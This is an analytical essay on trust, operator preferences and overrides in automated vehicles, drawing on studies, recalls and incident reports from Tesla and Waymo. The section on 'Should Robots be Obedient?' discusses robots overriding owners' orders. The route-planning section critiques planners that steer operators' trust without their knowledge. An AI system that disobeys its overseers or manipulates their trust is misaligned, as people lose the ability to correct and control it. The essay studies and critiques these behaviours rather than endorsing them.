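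Omeiza and colleagues measured feelings of safety and anxiety, which are only indirect evidence of trust. Those feelings changed with the accuracy of the car's perception, even though its driving stayed the same. The extra anxiety brought no benefit to a passenger who couldn't intervene. But a supervising driver would have good reason to be wary of a car that misidentified half of what it mentioned, even if it had driven well for four minutes. Vague explanations would have kept that driver calm, because they sound the same however much the car has identified correctly.

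Neither experiment had a car about to make a dangerous mistake, so they could show whether an explanation lowers trust too far, but not whether a convincing one keeps an operator from taking over when she should. The second error may be harder to notice. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway.

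### A test with two sides

An aid that calibrates trust must raise takeovers where the vehicle fails and lower them where it does not. To test this, researchers need both kinds of situation and a comparison without the aid. Consider driver B from the earlier simulator example, who took over in 4 of the 10 scenes in which the car was about to make a dangerous mistake and in 3 of the 10 safe ones. Suppose that she repeats the drive with three different aids, with these invented results:

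| | Takeovers in 10 dangerous scenes | Takeovers in 10 safe scenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Calibrating aid | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Reassuring aid | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Alarming aid | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Only the calibrating aid passes. The reassuring aid would probably raise her trust ratings and spare her two needless takeovers, but it would allow two additional dangerous mistakes. It would also raise her sensitivity, *d′*, from 0.27 to 0.44, so designers shouldn't rely on *d′* alone. The alarming aid prevents as many dangerous mistakes as the calibrating one but adds three needless takeovers.

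Ten scenes of each kind are too few to judge an aid with one driver. If the aid had no effect, chance would still produce a difference as large as that between 4 and 7 out of 10 about 37% of the time. Researchers therefore need many drivers. Some of the dangerous scenes should be ones that the vehicle fails to recognise. For a driver who already makes almost no needless takeovers, it is enough that the aid doesn't increase them.

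Trust ratings cannot replace this test. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) first led 42 people to trust an automated car too much or too little, then showed them 30 videos of takeover situations. The system was accurate 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Participants' stated trust soon adjusted to the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still reflected their initial trust. An aid could therefore correct drivers' stated trust before it changes their behaviour.

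### Cues for operators who seem to be wrong

A vehicle could stay silent until the operator seems to trust it too much or too little. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with 70 people who inspected roads for potholes from a simulated drone. At each of 24 checkpoints, participants either let the drone judge the picture or judged it themselves. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a thunderstorm. In a separate trial, people judging the pictures themselves had been right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a thunderstorm.

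The software inferred trust from these choices, on the assumption that a participant who chose the drone thought it more reliable than herself. Choosing the drone in the storm, when people were better, counted as a sign of overtrust, and choosing to work by hand in good weather counted as a sign of undertrust. If at least two of the last three choices were wrong in the same way, a message appeared saying "This choice might not be a good idea." All participants could see a display of the drone's current reliability, whether or not they received these cues.

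The weather changed after every eight checkpoints. The table gives the share of inspections that participants did by hand.

| Order of weather | Cues | First eight | Second eight | Third eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |

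People who started in good weather hardly reacted to the storm without cues, although the display showed that the drone had become unreliable. With cues, they did half of the storm inspections by hand. Given the success rates above, this would raise the share of correct results in the storm from about 58% to 65%. Much of the overtrust remained, since doing every inspection by hand would have given 79%.

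The evidence that the cues reduced overtrust is stronger than the evidence that they reduced undertrust. In the first group's storm, people with cues did 22 percentage points more of the task by hand than people without them, about twice the standard error of that difference. In the second group's good weather, they did 10 percentage points less by hand, which is smaller than the standard error and could easily be chance. Undertrust also mattered less in this task, because working by hand in good weather lowered accuracy by only about 5 points.

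Okamura and Yamada never asked participants how much they trusted the drone. Some may have changed their choices because a message criticised them, without changing their opinion of the drone. A supervising driver also makes few explicit choices of this kind. The method works only if the software can detect when the vehicle is unreliable. If it does not detect that glare has blinded the camera, it will classify a driver's justified takeover as undertrust.

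*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes software that tries to prevent people from wrongly choosing when to rely on an AI. The software can show a cue, the AI's confidence in its answer, and it predicts how likely the person is to hand over the next task with and without that cue. It shows the cue if that should bring the person's chance of relying on the AI closer to the AI's chance of success. In a test with 52 people, who could let an AI read distorted letters for them, the software left out many cues with little effect on the quality of their decisions. Decisions got worse when it left out cues at random.

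Matching reliance to a car's success rate would be dangerous. If the car gets a certain bend wrong once in 100 times, a driver who did this would leave it in charge on 99 of every 100 approaches. If she can drive the bend more safely herself, she should take over every time.

### Adjusting the display to trust and workload

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a controller that varies how much information a display shows. They tested it in a simulated search much like the one Bhat and colleagues later used. A robot surveyed each building for gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching a building took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but an injury added 20 seconds, so light armour saved time on average only if the chance of gunmen was below 20%. The simplest display showed the robot's finding and recommendation. The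 middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot perceived, and the highest level added more information.

The controller treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either low or high. It estimates trust from whether the person follows the recommendation, and workload from how long she takes to decide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person follows 95% of recommendations when her trust is high and 60% when it is low, and that the controller starts by treating the two as equally likely. She would then reject 5% of recommendations when her trust is high and 40% when it is low, so a rejection lowers the estimated chance that her trust is high from 50% to 11%. The controller also uses whether the robot's last recommendation was right. It then selects the level of detail with the best expected performance over time, since extra detail can correct misplaced trust but takes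 longer to read.

Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the controller against a robot whose display did not adapt, and concluded that adjusting the display's level of detail can optimise the joint performance of person and robot. But the controller's estimates rest on strong assumptions. A person may follow a recommendation because she has already reached the same conclusion, and the controller would count that as trust. She may also answer slowly because she is studying the danger bar, and the controller could wrongly classify this as overload and remove the bar while she is using it.

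The best level of detail also depends on how performance is scored. In this search, an injury carried a 20-second penalty. A carmaker using the method would have to penalize a missed hazard far more heavily, and the controller might then keep showing details that it would otherwise hide to save time.

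## Setting limits on how far plans follow the operator's preferences

Many cars have settings that change how the vehicle plans to drive. For example, a driver may be able to choose a longer gap to the vehicle ahead or a faster driving profile. These settings express an operator preference, which is how the operator would like the vehicle to weigh speed, comfort, rules and risk. A safety limit is a constraint on plans that no preference may relax. If the commuter likes to take bends fast, her car's designers have to decide how far its plans should follow that preference.

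### What people want from an automated car

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu et al., 2017) compared people's own driving in a simulator with the automated driving they preferred. People tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, though they believed the style they chose was their own. A carmaker that copied the commuter's driving might therefore give her a more aggressive car than she wants, even if she had asked for one that drives as she does.

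People also differ in how closely they want the car to drive like them. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum and colleagues (2023) built software that learns a driver's style and can then make it more or less aggressive. In studies with 54 people, how much users liked a car that drove like them depended on factors including their personality and how similar they thought the two styles were. A carmaker therefore can't simply make every car drive somewhat more gently than its owner.

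If most people want a car that drives defensively, a safety limit will rarely conflict with their preferences. The difficult cases are drivers who want to go faster or break a traffic rule, and Tesla has offered settings for both.

### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla released software that let some cars roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions. The driver had to enable the function in the profile settings of FSD Beta, as Tesla then called the system. The car had to be approaching at less than 5.6 mph, with enough visibility and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction. It also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car made a full stop. According to CarExpert, the "Assertive" mode also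 kept a closer gap to the car in front and changed lanes more often.

Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to disable the rolling-stop function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with rolling stops. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Musk's reply that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear.

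Musk was partly right, because the conditions excluded the most obvious dangers, but two of the conditions depended on what the car had detected, so it could still roll through if its cameras missed a cyclist. A full stop gives both the car and the driver time to look again. If the driver of a car rolling at 5.6 mph notices the cyclist and takes a second to brake, the car travels another 2.5 metres into the junction in that second. She is also less likely to be alert to danger, because she chose the setting and expects the car to roll.

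A crash-free record is weak evidence that rolling stops are safe unless we know how many rolling stops it covers. If one in a million rolling stops caused a crash, there would still be about a 90% chance of no crashes in 100,000 of them.

Removing the setting did not guarantee full stops. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta in February 2023, partly because the software did not always stop completely or follow speed limits. A pedestrian in the junction faces the same danger whether a car breaks a rule at its driver's request or because of a software error.

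### The "Mad Max" profile

Tesla introduced a faster profile called "Mad Max" in October 2025. According to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the release note describes it as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another Tesla profile. Some drivers wrote on social media that cars using Mad Max could exceed the speed limit. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA said on 24 October that it was seeking information from Tesla, and that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

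A faster profile makes that responsibility harder to carry out. Suppose a car fails to detect a stopped lorry 200 metres ahead. At 120 km/h an attentive driver has 3.6 seconds to notice the error and start braking hard. At 140 km/h she has 2.4 seconds, because braking takes about 108 metres instead of 80. More frequent lane changes also give her more manoeuvres to check.

Evidence of harm from the profile is thin. An entry in the OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), part of an AI incident monitor, classifies one article about the profile as describing a hazard. The profile could plausibly lead to accidents, but the article reported none.

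vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025) reproduces a complaint from the owner of a 2026 Model Y who wanted the car to drive more slowly. Version 13 of FSD had let drivers set a maximum speed, such as 10% or 15% above the limit. The owner wrote that version 14 removed this option from the Standard profile, and that the car now often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively to pass slower vehicles. One complaint can't establish how common this was. But carmakers can nearly always honour a driver's choice of maximum speed safely, and a choice between ready-made profiles doesn't replace it.

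NHTSA's inquiry into FSD's traffic violations was already open when the "Mad Max" profile appeared. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the inquiry, allows investigators to consider other kinds of violation if they receive evidence of them. However, in its December letter to Tesla, NHTSA defined the alleged defect by how FSD responds to signals, signs and lane markings, and did not include speeding among its examples. The agency appears not to have announced a recall or a separate investigation of the profile.

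NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a related petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. On 9 October 2026 the agency began evaluating whether to grant it. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and four reported incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA's answer about "Mad Max" would not apply here, because a passenger in a driverless taxi isn't responsible for its speed.

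### Weighted sums and safety limits

A designer could weight a preference and add it to a plan's other costs, as Zhang and colleagues did with distance from the expected plan. In the earlier example, plan A had a cost of 10 and a distance of 0, and plan B had a cost of 6 and a distance of 3. Suppose a plan C has a cost of 7 and a distance of 1.

| Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Chosen by the weighted sum | Chosen with a cost limit of 8 |
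|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 6.75 | 7.25 | B | B |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 9 | C | C |
| 4 | 10 | 18 | 11 | A | C |

Without a limit, the planner can accept any risk if the operator's preferences are weighted heavily enough. If plan A cost 1,000 because it might cause a crash, the planner would still choose it by weighted sum at any weight above 993. A cost limit of 8 rules out plan A before the plans are compared, whatever the weight. The planner then chooses between B and C based on the operator's expectations.

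Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, developed this approach because they considered weights unreliable. Cost and distance are on different scales, so a designer can't easily tell how much danger a given weight will allow. They illustrate the problem with a robot that hands a box to a person. The person expects the robot to put the box down nearby, next to a cup. If the cup is empty, knocking it over does no harm, but if it holds water, the spill could cause an electric shock. A person who can't see into the cup expects the same action in both cases, and a planner that gives her expectations too much weight will take that action even when the cup holds water.

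Their planner calculates a plan's return, which is the total reward the robot can expect from it, in two ways. One calculation uses the robot's own model of the world and the other uses the model the person is believed to have. The planner looks for the plan with the highest return in the person's model, but considers only plans that satisfy

return in the robot's model ≥ *δ* × best possible return in the robot's model

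where the designer sets *δ* between 0 and 1. The condition must hold from every situation the robot could be in, so a plan can't start safely and become unacceptable halfway.

In the example, suppose reaching the destination earns 100 points, so plans A, B and C have returns of 90, 94 and 93. A cost limit of 8 means a return of at least 92, so *δ* is 92/94, or about 0.979. If the designer chose 0.95 instead, the minimum would fall to 89.3 and plan A would be allowed again. The reward for arriving is necessary because the formula fails when every return is negative. With costs alone, the best plan, B, would have a return of −6, which is below the minimum of 0.979 × −6, or about −5.87.

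Hanni and colleagues tried the method on a robot that fetched a napkin for someone at a table with a vase of water on it. The robot's most efficient plan was to leave the napkin beside the vase, away from the person, who expected it beside her plate. With *δ* at 0.85, the robot drove round the table and put the napkin by the plate. The looser limit of 0.80 also let the robot handle the vase, so it moved the vase out of the way first. Both plans met the person's expectation but were less efficient.

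Computing time is an obstacle to using the method in a car. On a simulated grid of 20 squares, the exact search took about 90 minutes on a laptop when *δ* was 0.90. A quicker search, which finds one acceptable plan rather than all the best ones, took about a second. A car has to update its plan several times a second in far more complicated surroundings.

A limit on total cost is also an imperfect way to ensure safety. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour has a low return, but a rare disaster can have little effect on an average. Suppose a plan costs 5 and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, which the designer counts as a cost of 10,000. Its expected cost is 6, the same as plan B's, so it passes. Plan A might be perfectly safe and fail only because it is slow. In later work, Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) address this by limiting safety risk separately from any loss of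 performance. A carmaker could likewise cap the probability of a crash and then decide how much delay to accept.

Neither kind of limit can correct errors in the vehicle's model of the road. If the cameras miss a stalled trailer, a plan that drives into it will score well and appear safe.

### Planning to gain trust

Some planners consider how a plan will affect the operator's trust. They may choose a longer route because they predict that the operator will trust the vehicle more and interrupt it less. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a route planner of this kind. The researchers showed 100 people online videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, a stopped truck in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. Participants said whether they would take over and then rated their trust, nine times each. The researchers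 used these answers to estimate how each event changes trust and how trust affects takeovers.

The planner gives points for each stretch of road:

| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Oncoming truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car handles it safely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An empty stretch earns 5. The planner uses the same points to predict takeovers:

chance of leaving the car in charge = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

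*x* = *b* × (points for success) + (1 − *b*) × (points for failure)

Here *b* is the driver's estimate of the probability that the car will cope, which rises with her trust. At a pedestrian crossing, a driver leaves the car in charge 86% of the time if her *b* is 0.9, but only 14% of the time if it is 0.6. A small gain in trust before the crossing can therefore prevent many takeovers.

The planner chose a route with the oncoming truck first, then an empty road, the obstacle and finally the pedestrian. A version that ignored changes in trust chose a route with the same events but with the pedestrian first. Twenty-two people then tried one of the two routes in a driving simulator, 11 on each. Those on the trust-based route took over less often, scored significantly more points and generally reported more trust.

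The points provide little information beyond the number of takeovers. A driver who never took over would have scored 11 on either route, so participants' scores differed only because they took over at different events. The takeover formula also fitted the oncoming truck event poorly. It predicts that even a driver who is certain the car will handle the truck takes over in 27% of cases, but none of the 22 did.

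Sheng and colleagues assumed that the car would handle every event safely, so every takeover was needless and more trust was always better. With a car that sometimes fails, the same point values would produce dangerous plans. Leaving the car in charge at a crossing earns 3 points for a success and −9 for a failure, so on average it scores higher than taking over as long as the car hits fewer than one pedestrian in four.

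One objection to this kind of planning is that it manages operators instead of informing them. Watching the car pass an oncoming truck teaches a driver almost nothing about whether it will stop for a pedestrian, but seeing it pass the truck first makes her trust it more by the time she reaches the crossing. If the car fails at one crossing in 100, she is then less likely to brake at that one. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people would be more guarded with social media if they realised that the platforms were profiling them. Similarly, a driver following a route marked "recommended" may not realise that the car chose it partly for its effect on her.

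The objection is weaker when the driver knows what the planner is doing. Someone who doubts her car on city streets may happily take a longer motorway route, and Sheng and colleagues give this as a reason for their work. They also calculated the shortest route, the route that produced the most trust on arrival and a compromise between them, and suggest letting users choose. A screen showing which route is shorter and which avoids pedestrian crossings would inform that choice. The planner could also aim for trust that matches the car's reliability at each kind of event, rather than maximum trust.

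### When a robot should not obey

An operator can also express a preference as an order, and the order may be a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that always obeys with one that works out what its owner values and acts on that. They assume that people usually give good orders but sometimes slip:

chance of an order ∝ e^(value / *β*)

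The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* measures how error-prone the person is. When *β* is near zero, she always gives the best order, and when it is very high, she chooses at random. Suppose that staying behind a lorry is worth 4 to a driver, overtaking is worth 2, and *β* is 2. She will then mistakenly order the car to overtake 27% of the time.

A robot that has seen many of its owner's orders can estimate that she prefers to stay behind the car ahead, and treat an order to overtake as a slip. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its best estimate of her values does at least as well for her, on average, as one that always obeys. It does better unless she never makes mistakes, in which case obeying every order is best. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

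The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the person and the robot want the same outcome, that the person knows what she values, and that the robot's model includes everything she cares about. The analysed version also treats each decision as independent of the next, whereas decisions in driving affect later ones.

A robot that disobeys can do worse than one that obeys if its model of the person's values leaves something out. Suppose a car models its driver as caring only about speed and comfort. She tells it to brake early and wait behind a cyclist, which is slower and less smooth than passing. No weighting of speed and comfort would make waiting the best choice, so the car treats her instruction as a mistake and passes. She was thinking of the cyclist, whom the model leaves out.

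In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model would have led it to the same actions. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

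"Should Robots be Obedient?" gives the example of a self-driving car, which should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

The result concerns only what is good for the owner. If an owner cares more about saving two minutes than about a cyclist's safety, a robot that understood her preferences perfectly and acted on them would pass the cyclist too closely, and a robot that simply obeyed her might do the same. The advice to err on the side of obedience therefore makes sense for choosing among plans that already meet a safety limit.

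### The case for following preferences

Designers can also set limits that are too strict. A driver who finds her car too cautious may override it or switch off the automation and drive herself, which could be more dangerous than letting the car drive somewhat faster. The trust-based route planner draws on similar findings about drivers who take over from cars they distrust.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people driving manually have 10 crashes per million miles. A cautious profile has 4, but drivers find it so slow that they use it for only half their miles. A faster profile has 5, and they use it for 90% of their miles.

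| | Crashes per million miles when engaged | Share of miles engaged | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious profile | 4 | 50% | 7.0 |
| Brisk profile | 5 | 90% | 5.5 |
| Very fast profile | 8 | 90% | 8.2 |

The brisk profile is less safe than the cautious one when it is on, but it prevents more crashes overall because people use it more. But at 90% use, a profile must have fewer than about 6.7 crashes per million miles to prevent more crashes than the cautious one, and the very fast profile does not meet that limit.

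A carmaker could measure these quantities by comparing crashes and use under each profile, including the miles people drive manually. It would have to account for the possibility that people who choose a fast profile also drive faster on their own. Without such figures, a profile's popularity doesn't show that offering it makes anyone safer.

### Risk to other road users

A driver who selects a faster profile gets the benefit but shares the risk with people who had no say in the choice. On a 10 km trip through a town, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves two minutes at most. If a child steps into the road 28 metres ahead and braking starts one second later, the car stops just short of the child at 50 km/h, but at 60 km/h it hits the child at about 39 km/h.

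The red-light crashes in NHTSA's inquiry involved other vehicles, and four of the six caused injuries. Holding the driver responsible may compensate victims and make drivers more careful, but it gives pedestrians no control over which profile an approaching car is using.

Designers can therefore give the operator the most freedom over choices that mainly affect her. She can choose a longer route, gentler acceleration or a larger gap to the vehicle ahead with little effect on anyone else's safety. A smaller gap endangers the people in that vehicle, and a higher speed or an incomplete stop endangers anyone crossing the road, so those settings need limits that she can't change. The limits should also vary with the situation, because a speed that is acceptable on an empty main road may not be outside a school.

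Traffic law supplies many of these limits, but following it strictly isn't always best, as when a solid line kept the Delft car stuck behind a cyclist. If an exception is worth making, someone accountable to other road users should decide on it. Tesla wrote its own exception for all-way stops, with conditions meant to make it safe, and let each driver decide whether to switch it on. Pedestrians and cyclists at those junctions had no say in that decision, and the car gave way to them only if it detected them.

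## Handling instructions and overrides from the operator

An operator can instruct the vehicle ahead of time by choosing a driving profile, or step in at the moment of decision by answering a question from the vehicle or pressing a pedal. An operator who steps in may be wrong, and the vehicle may have evidence that contradicts them, so its designers have to decide in advance whether the vehicle should follow the operator or the evidence.

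### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two fold-out stop signs extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

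An empty driverless Waymo taxi, approaching a school bus from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The taxi sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and one more car followed. There was no crash.

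The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No" or how Waymo's software weighed the answer. Four drivers had already passed the bus by then, which could have suggested to an observer that its signals were off.

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for passing stopped school buses, but the cause was different. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has features to keep vehicles from holding up buses and other priority traffic. After an update in autumn 2025, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as being in the way and move off. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated every affected vehicle so that the software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. The recall report doesn't mention wrong answers from remote staff.

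Violations continued after the update. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The NTSB is investigating separately. In January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that this would probably take 12 to 14 months, and the board does not appear to have named a probable cause yet.

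### What companies told the Senate about remote staff

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The other six replies show that the job differs between companies. Motional's vehicles send remote staff a proposed plan to approve or replace. Zoox's staff can see what the vehicle detects and what it intends to do. Tesla's staff can also drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

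According to Waymo's reply, about 70 agents are on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for more than 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 paid trips a week. That is about 1.8 minutes of staff time per trip. Agents answer in seconds on average, and the vehicle usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. Waymo measures agents on correctness and speed, and withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained.

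*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often staff help their vehicles. None of the published replies gives an error rate for staff either, so an outsider can't work out how much weight an agent's answer deserves.

The report also raises the possibility that the agent in the Austin case had no US driving licence or saw outdated pictures. Neither is a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and the Waymo agents with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The delay from Waymo's US centres is typically 150 milliseconds each way, and the signals were on for much longer.

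The strongest criticism from Markey's office is that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that a vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. The companies mostly describe rejecting a dangerous path. Motional's vehicles, for instance, will not follow a suggested route if they detect an object in it. But the Austin agent gave the taxi false information rather than a path. A check for obstacles might find nothing wrong with driving past a bus in an empty lane, because the danger is a child who has not stepped out yet. Software therefore needs a way to check the answers agents give as well as the routes they suggest.

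### How much a "No" should count

One way is to combine the answer with the vehicle's own evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and that agents are wrong 5% of the time whether the signals are on or off. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are on in 900 and off in 100. Agents wrongly answer "No" in 45 of the 900 and rightly answer "No" in 95 of the 100. The chance that the signals are on after a "No" is therefore

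45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

A "No" from an agent who is right 95% of the time lowers the chance that the school bus is active from 90% to 32%, so the car would still pass an active school bus about one in three times it obeyed a "No".

| Vehicle's estimate before asking | After a "No", agents wrong 1% of the time | Wrong 5% | Wrong 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 8% | 32% | 50% |
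| 99% | 50% | 84% | 92% |

If the vehicle considers both answers equally likely, the chance that the agent is right depends only on the agent's error rate. If the vehicle is 99% sure and an agent who errs once in 100 answers disagrees, the chance that the vehicle is right falls to 50%. This calculation works only if the vehicle's estimate is accurate. Engineers also need the agents' error rate for the type of question being asked, because people may answer questions about blocked lanes better than questions about signals.

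### A threshold for proceeding

The car should go only if the chance that the signals are on is low enough. If *H* is the harm of passing an active bus and *D* is the cost of waiting needlessly, going is the better choice when that chance is below

*D* / (*D* + *H*)

A designer who considers an illegal pass 99 times as bad as a needless wait would let the car pass only if the chance that the pass is illegal is below 1%. One "No" leaves that chance at 32%, so the car should stay where it is.

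Waiting for a school bus usually causes only a short delay. On 1 December 2025, a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to the Austin school district, as reported in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waiting would probably have delayed the car by a minute or two. But if a bus is parked with its signals off, the car could wait much longer and block a lane. Many stationary cars can also do serious harm. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a blackout in San Francisco when hundreds of Waymo taxis stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles. A car that waits therefore needs an alternative to waiting, such as a different route or a visit from field staff.

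### Second opinions, better questions and shared evidence

The car could ask a second agent whenever the first answers "No". If the agents' mistakes are independent, the chance that the signals are on falls to 2.4% after two "No"s and 0.13% after three. But a bad camera angle or an ambiguous question could mislead both agents. If the second agent repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the chance after two "No"s is still about 20%. The second agent should therefore not see the first answer, and ideally should get a different camera view.

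Each extra answer delays the car by a few seconds and takes little staff time. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If there were 5,000 such meetings and each needed an extra ten-second check, the checks would take 14 hours a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty at all times provides roughly 11,800 hours a week.

Rewording the prompt could make mistakes less likely. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. A better prompt would ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. If the agent answered that it wasn't a school bus, and the car had strong evidence that it was, the software could identify the exact point of conflict. The extra questions take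 a few seconds, and the car will wait longer whenever the agent can't tell.

The vehicle could also show the agent its evidence, such as a picture with the stop arms outlined and the 90% estimate beside it. This could help the agent notice a stop arm, but it might also encourage them to agree with the software when it is wrong. Suppose that, with this evidence, agents miss only 1% of active signals but wrongly confirm 30% of inactive ones. After a "No", there is still an 11% chance that the signals are on. The vehicle makes far fewer illegal passes but waits needlessly six times as often.

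| What the car requires before it goes | Illegal passes in 1,000 stops | Stops with signals off where it keeps waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One "No" | 45 | 5 |
| Two "No"s, with half of all mistakes repeated | 22 or 23 | 7 or 8 |
| One "No" from an agent who has seen the car's evidence | 9 | 30 |
| Two "No"s, with independent mistakes | 2 | 10 |
| Three "No"s, with independent mistakes | 0.1 | 14 |
| The bus has driven away | 0 | 100 |

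It makes sense to ask the agent before showing the evidence, so that the agent's first answer is independent of the software's. The car displays its evidence only if the two answers disagree, which adds a few seconds to the 14% of stops where the agent answers "No".

A company can also reduce how often its cars need to ask for help. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests milder measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid bus stops. A longer route might add a few minutes to a passenger's trip, while a pause in service could lose the company several hours of business each school day.

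### The override in Katy, Texas

A supervising driver can override the car without a takeover request. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where it had to turn right. It went straight on and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car hit the house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

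The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026). He also said he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The searches suggest that he wanted a faster car, but not that he wanted to drive at 70 mph towards a house. The pedal data show how far the pedal went down, but they don't show whether he wanted more speed, mistook the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

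### Whether a car should refuse the accelerator

The case for letting a car refuse to accelerate holds whether the driver pressed the wrong pedal, was unconscious, or wanted to go faster. In the first two cases, he wasn't telling the car to accelerate, so the car would not have been disobeying him. In the third, he was imposing a risk on people who had no say in it, and a safety limit should apply to the pedal as well as to a driving profile.

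Pedal error is an especially strong reason for the car to limit acceleration, because the driver's reaction can make the error worse. A driver who thinks her foot is on the brake may press the accelerator harder when the car doesn't slow. By the time she understands the mistake, she may have little road left. A car held to 30 mph can stop in about 13 metres under hard braking, but a car travelling at 70 mph needs about 70 metres.

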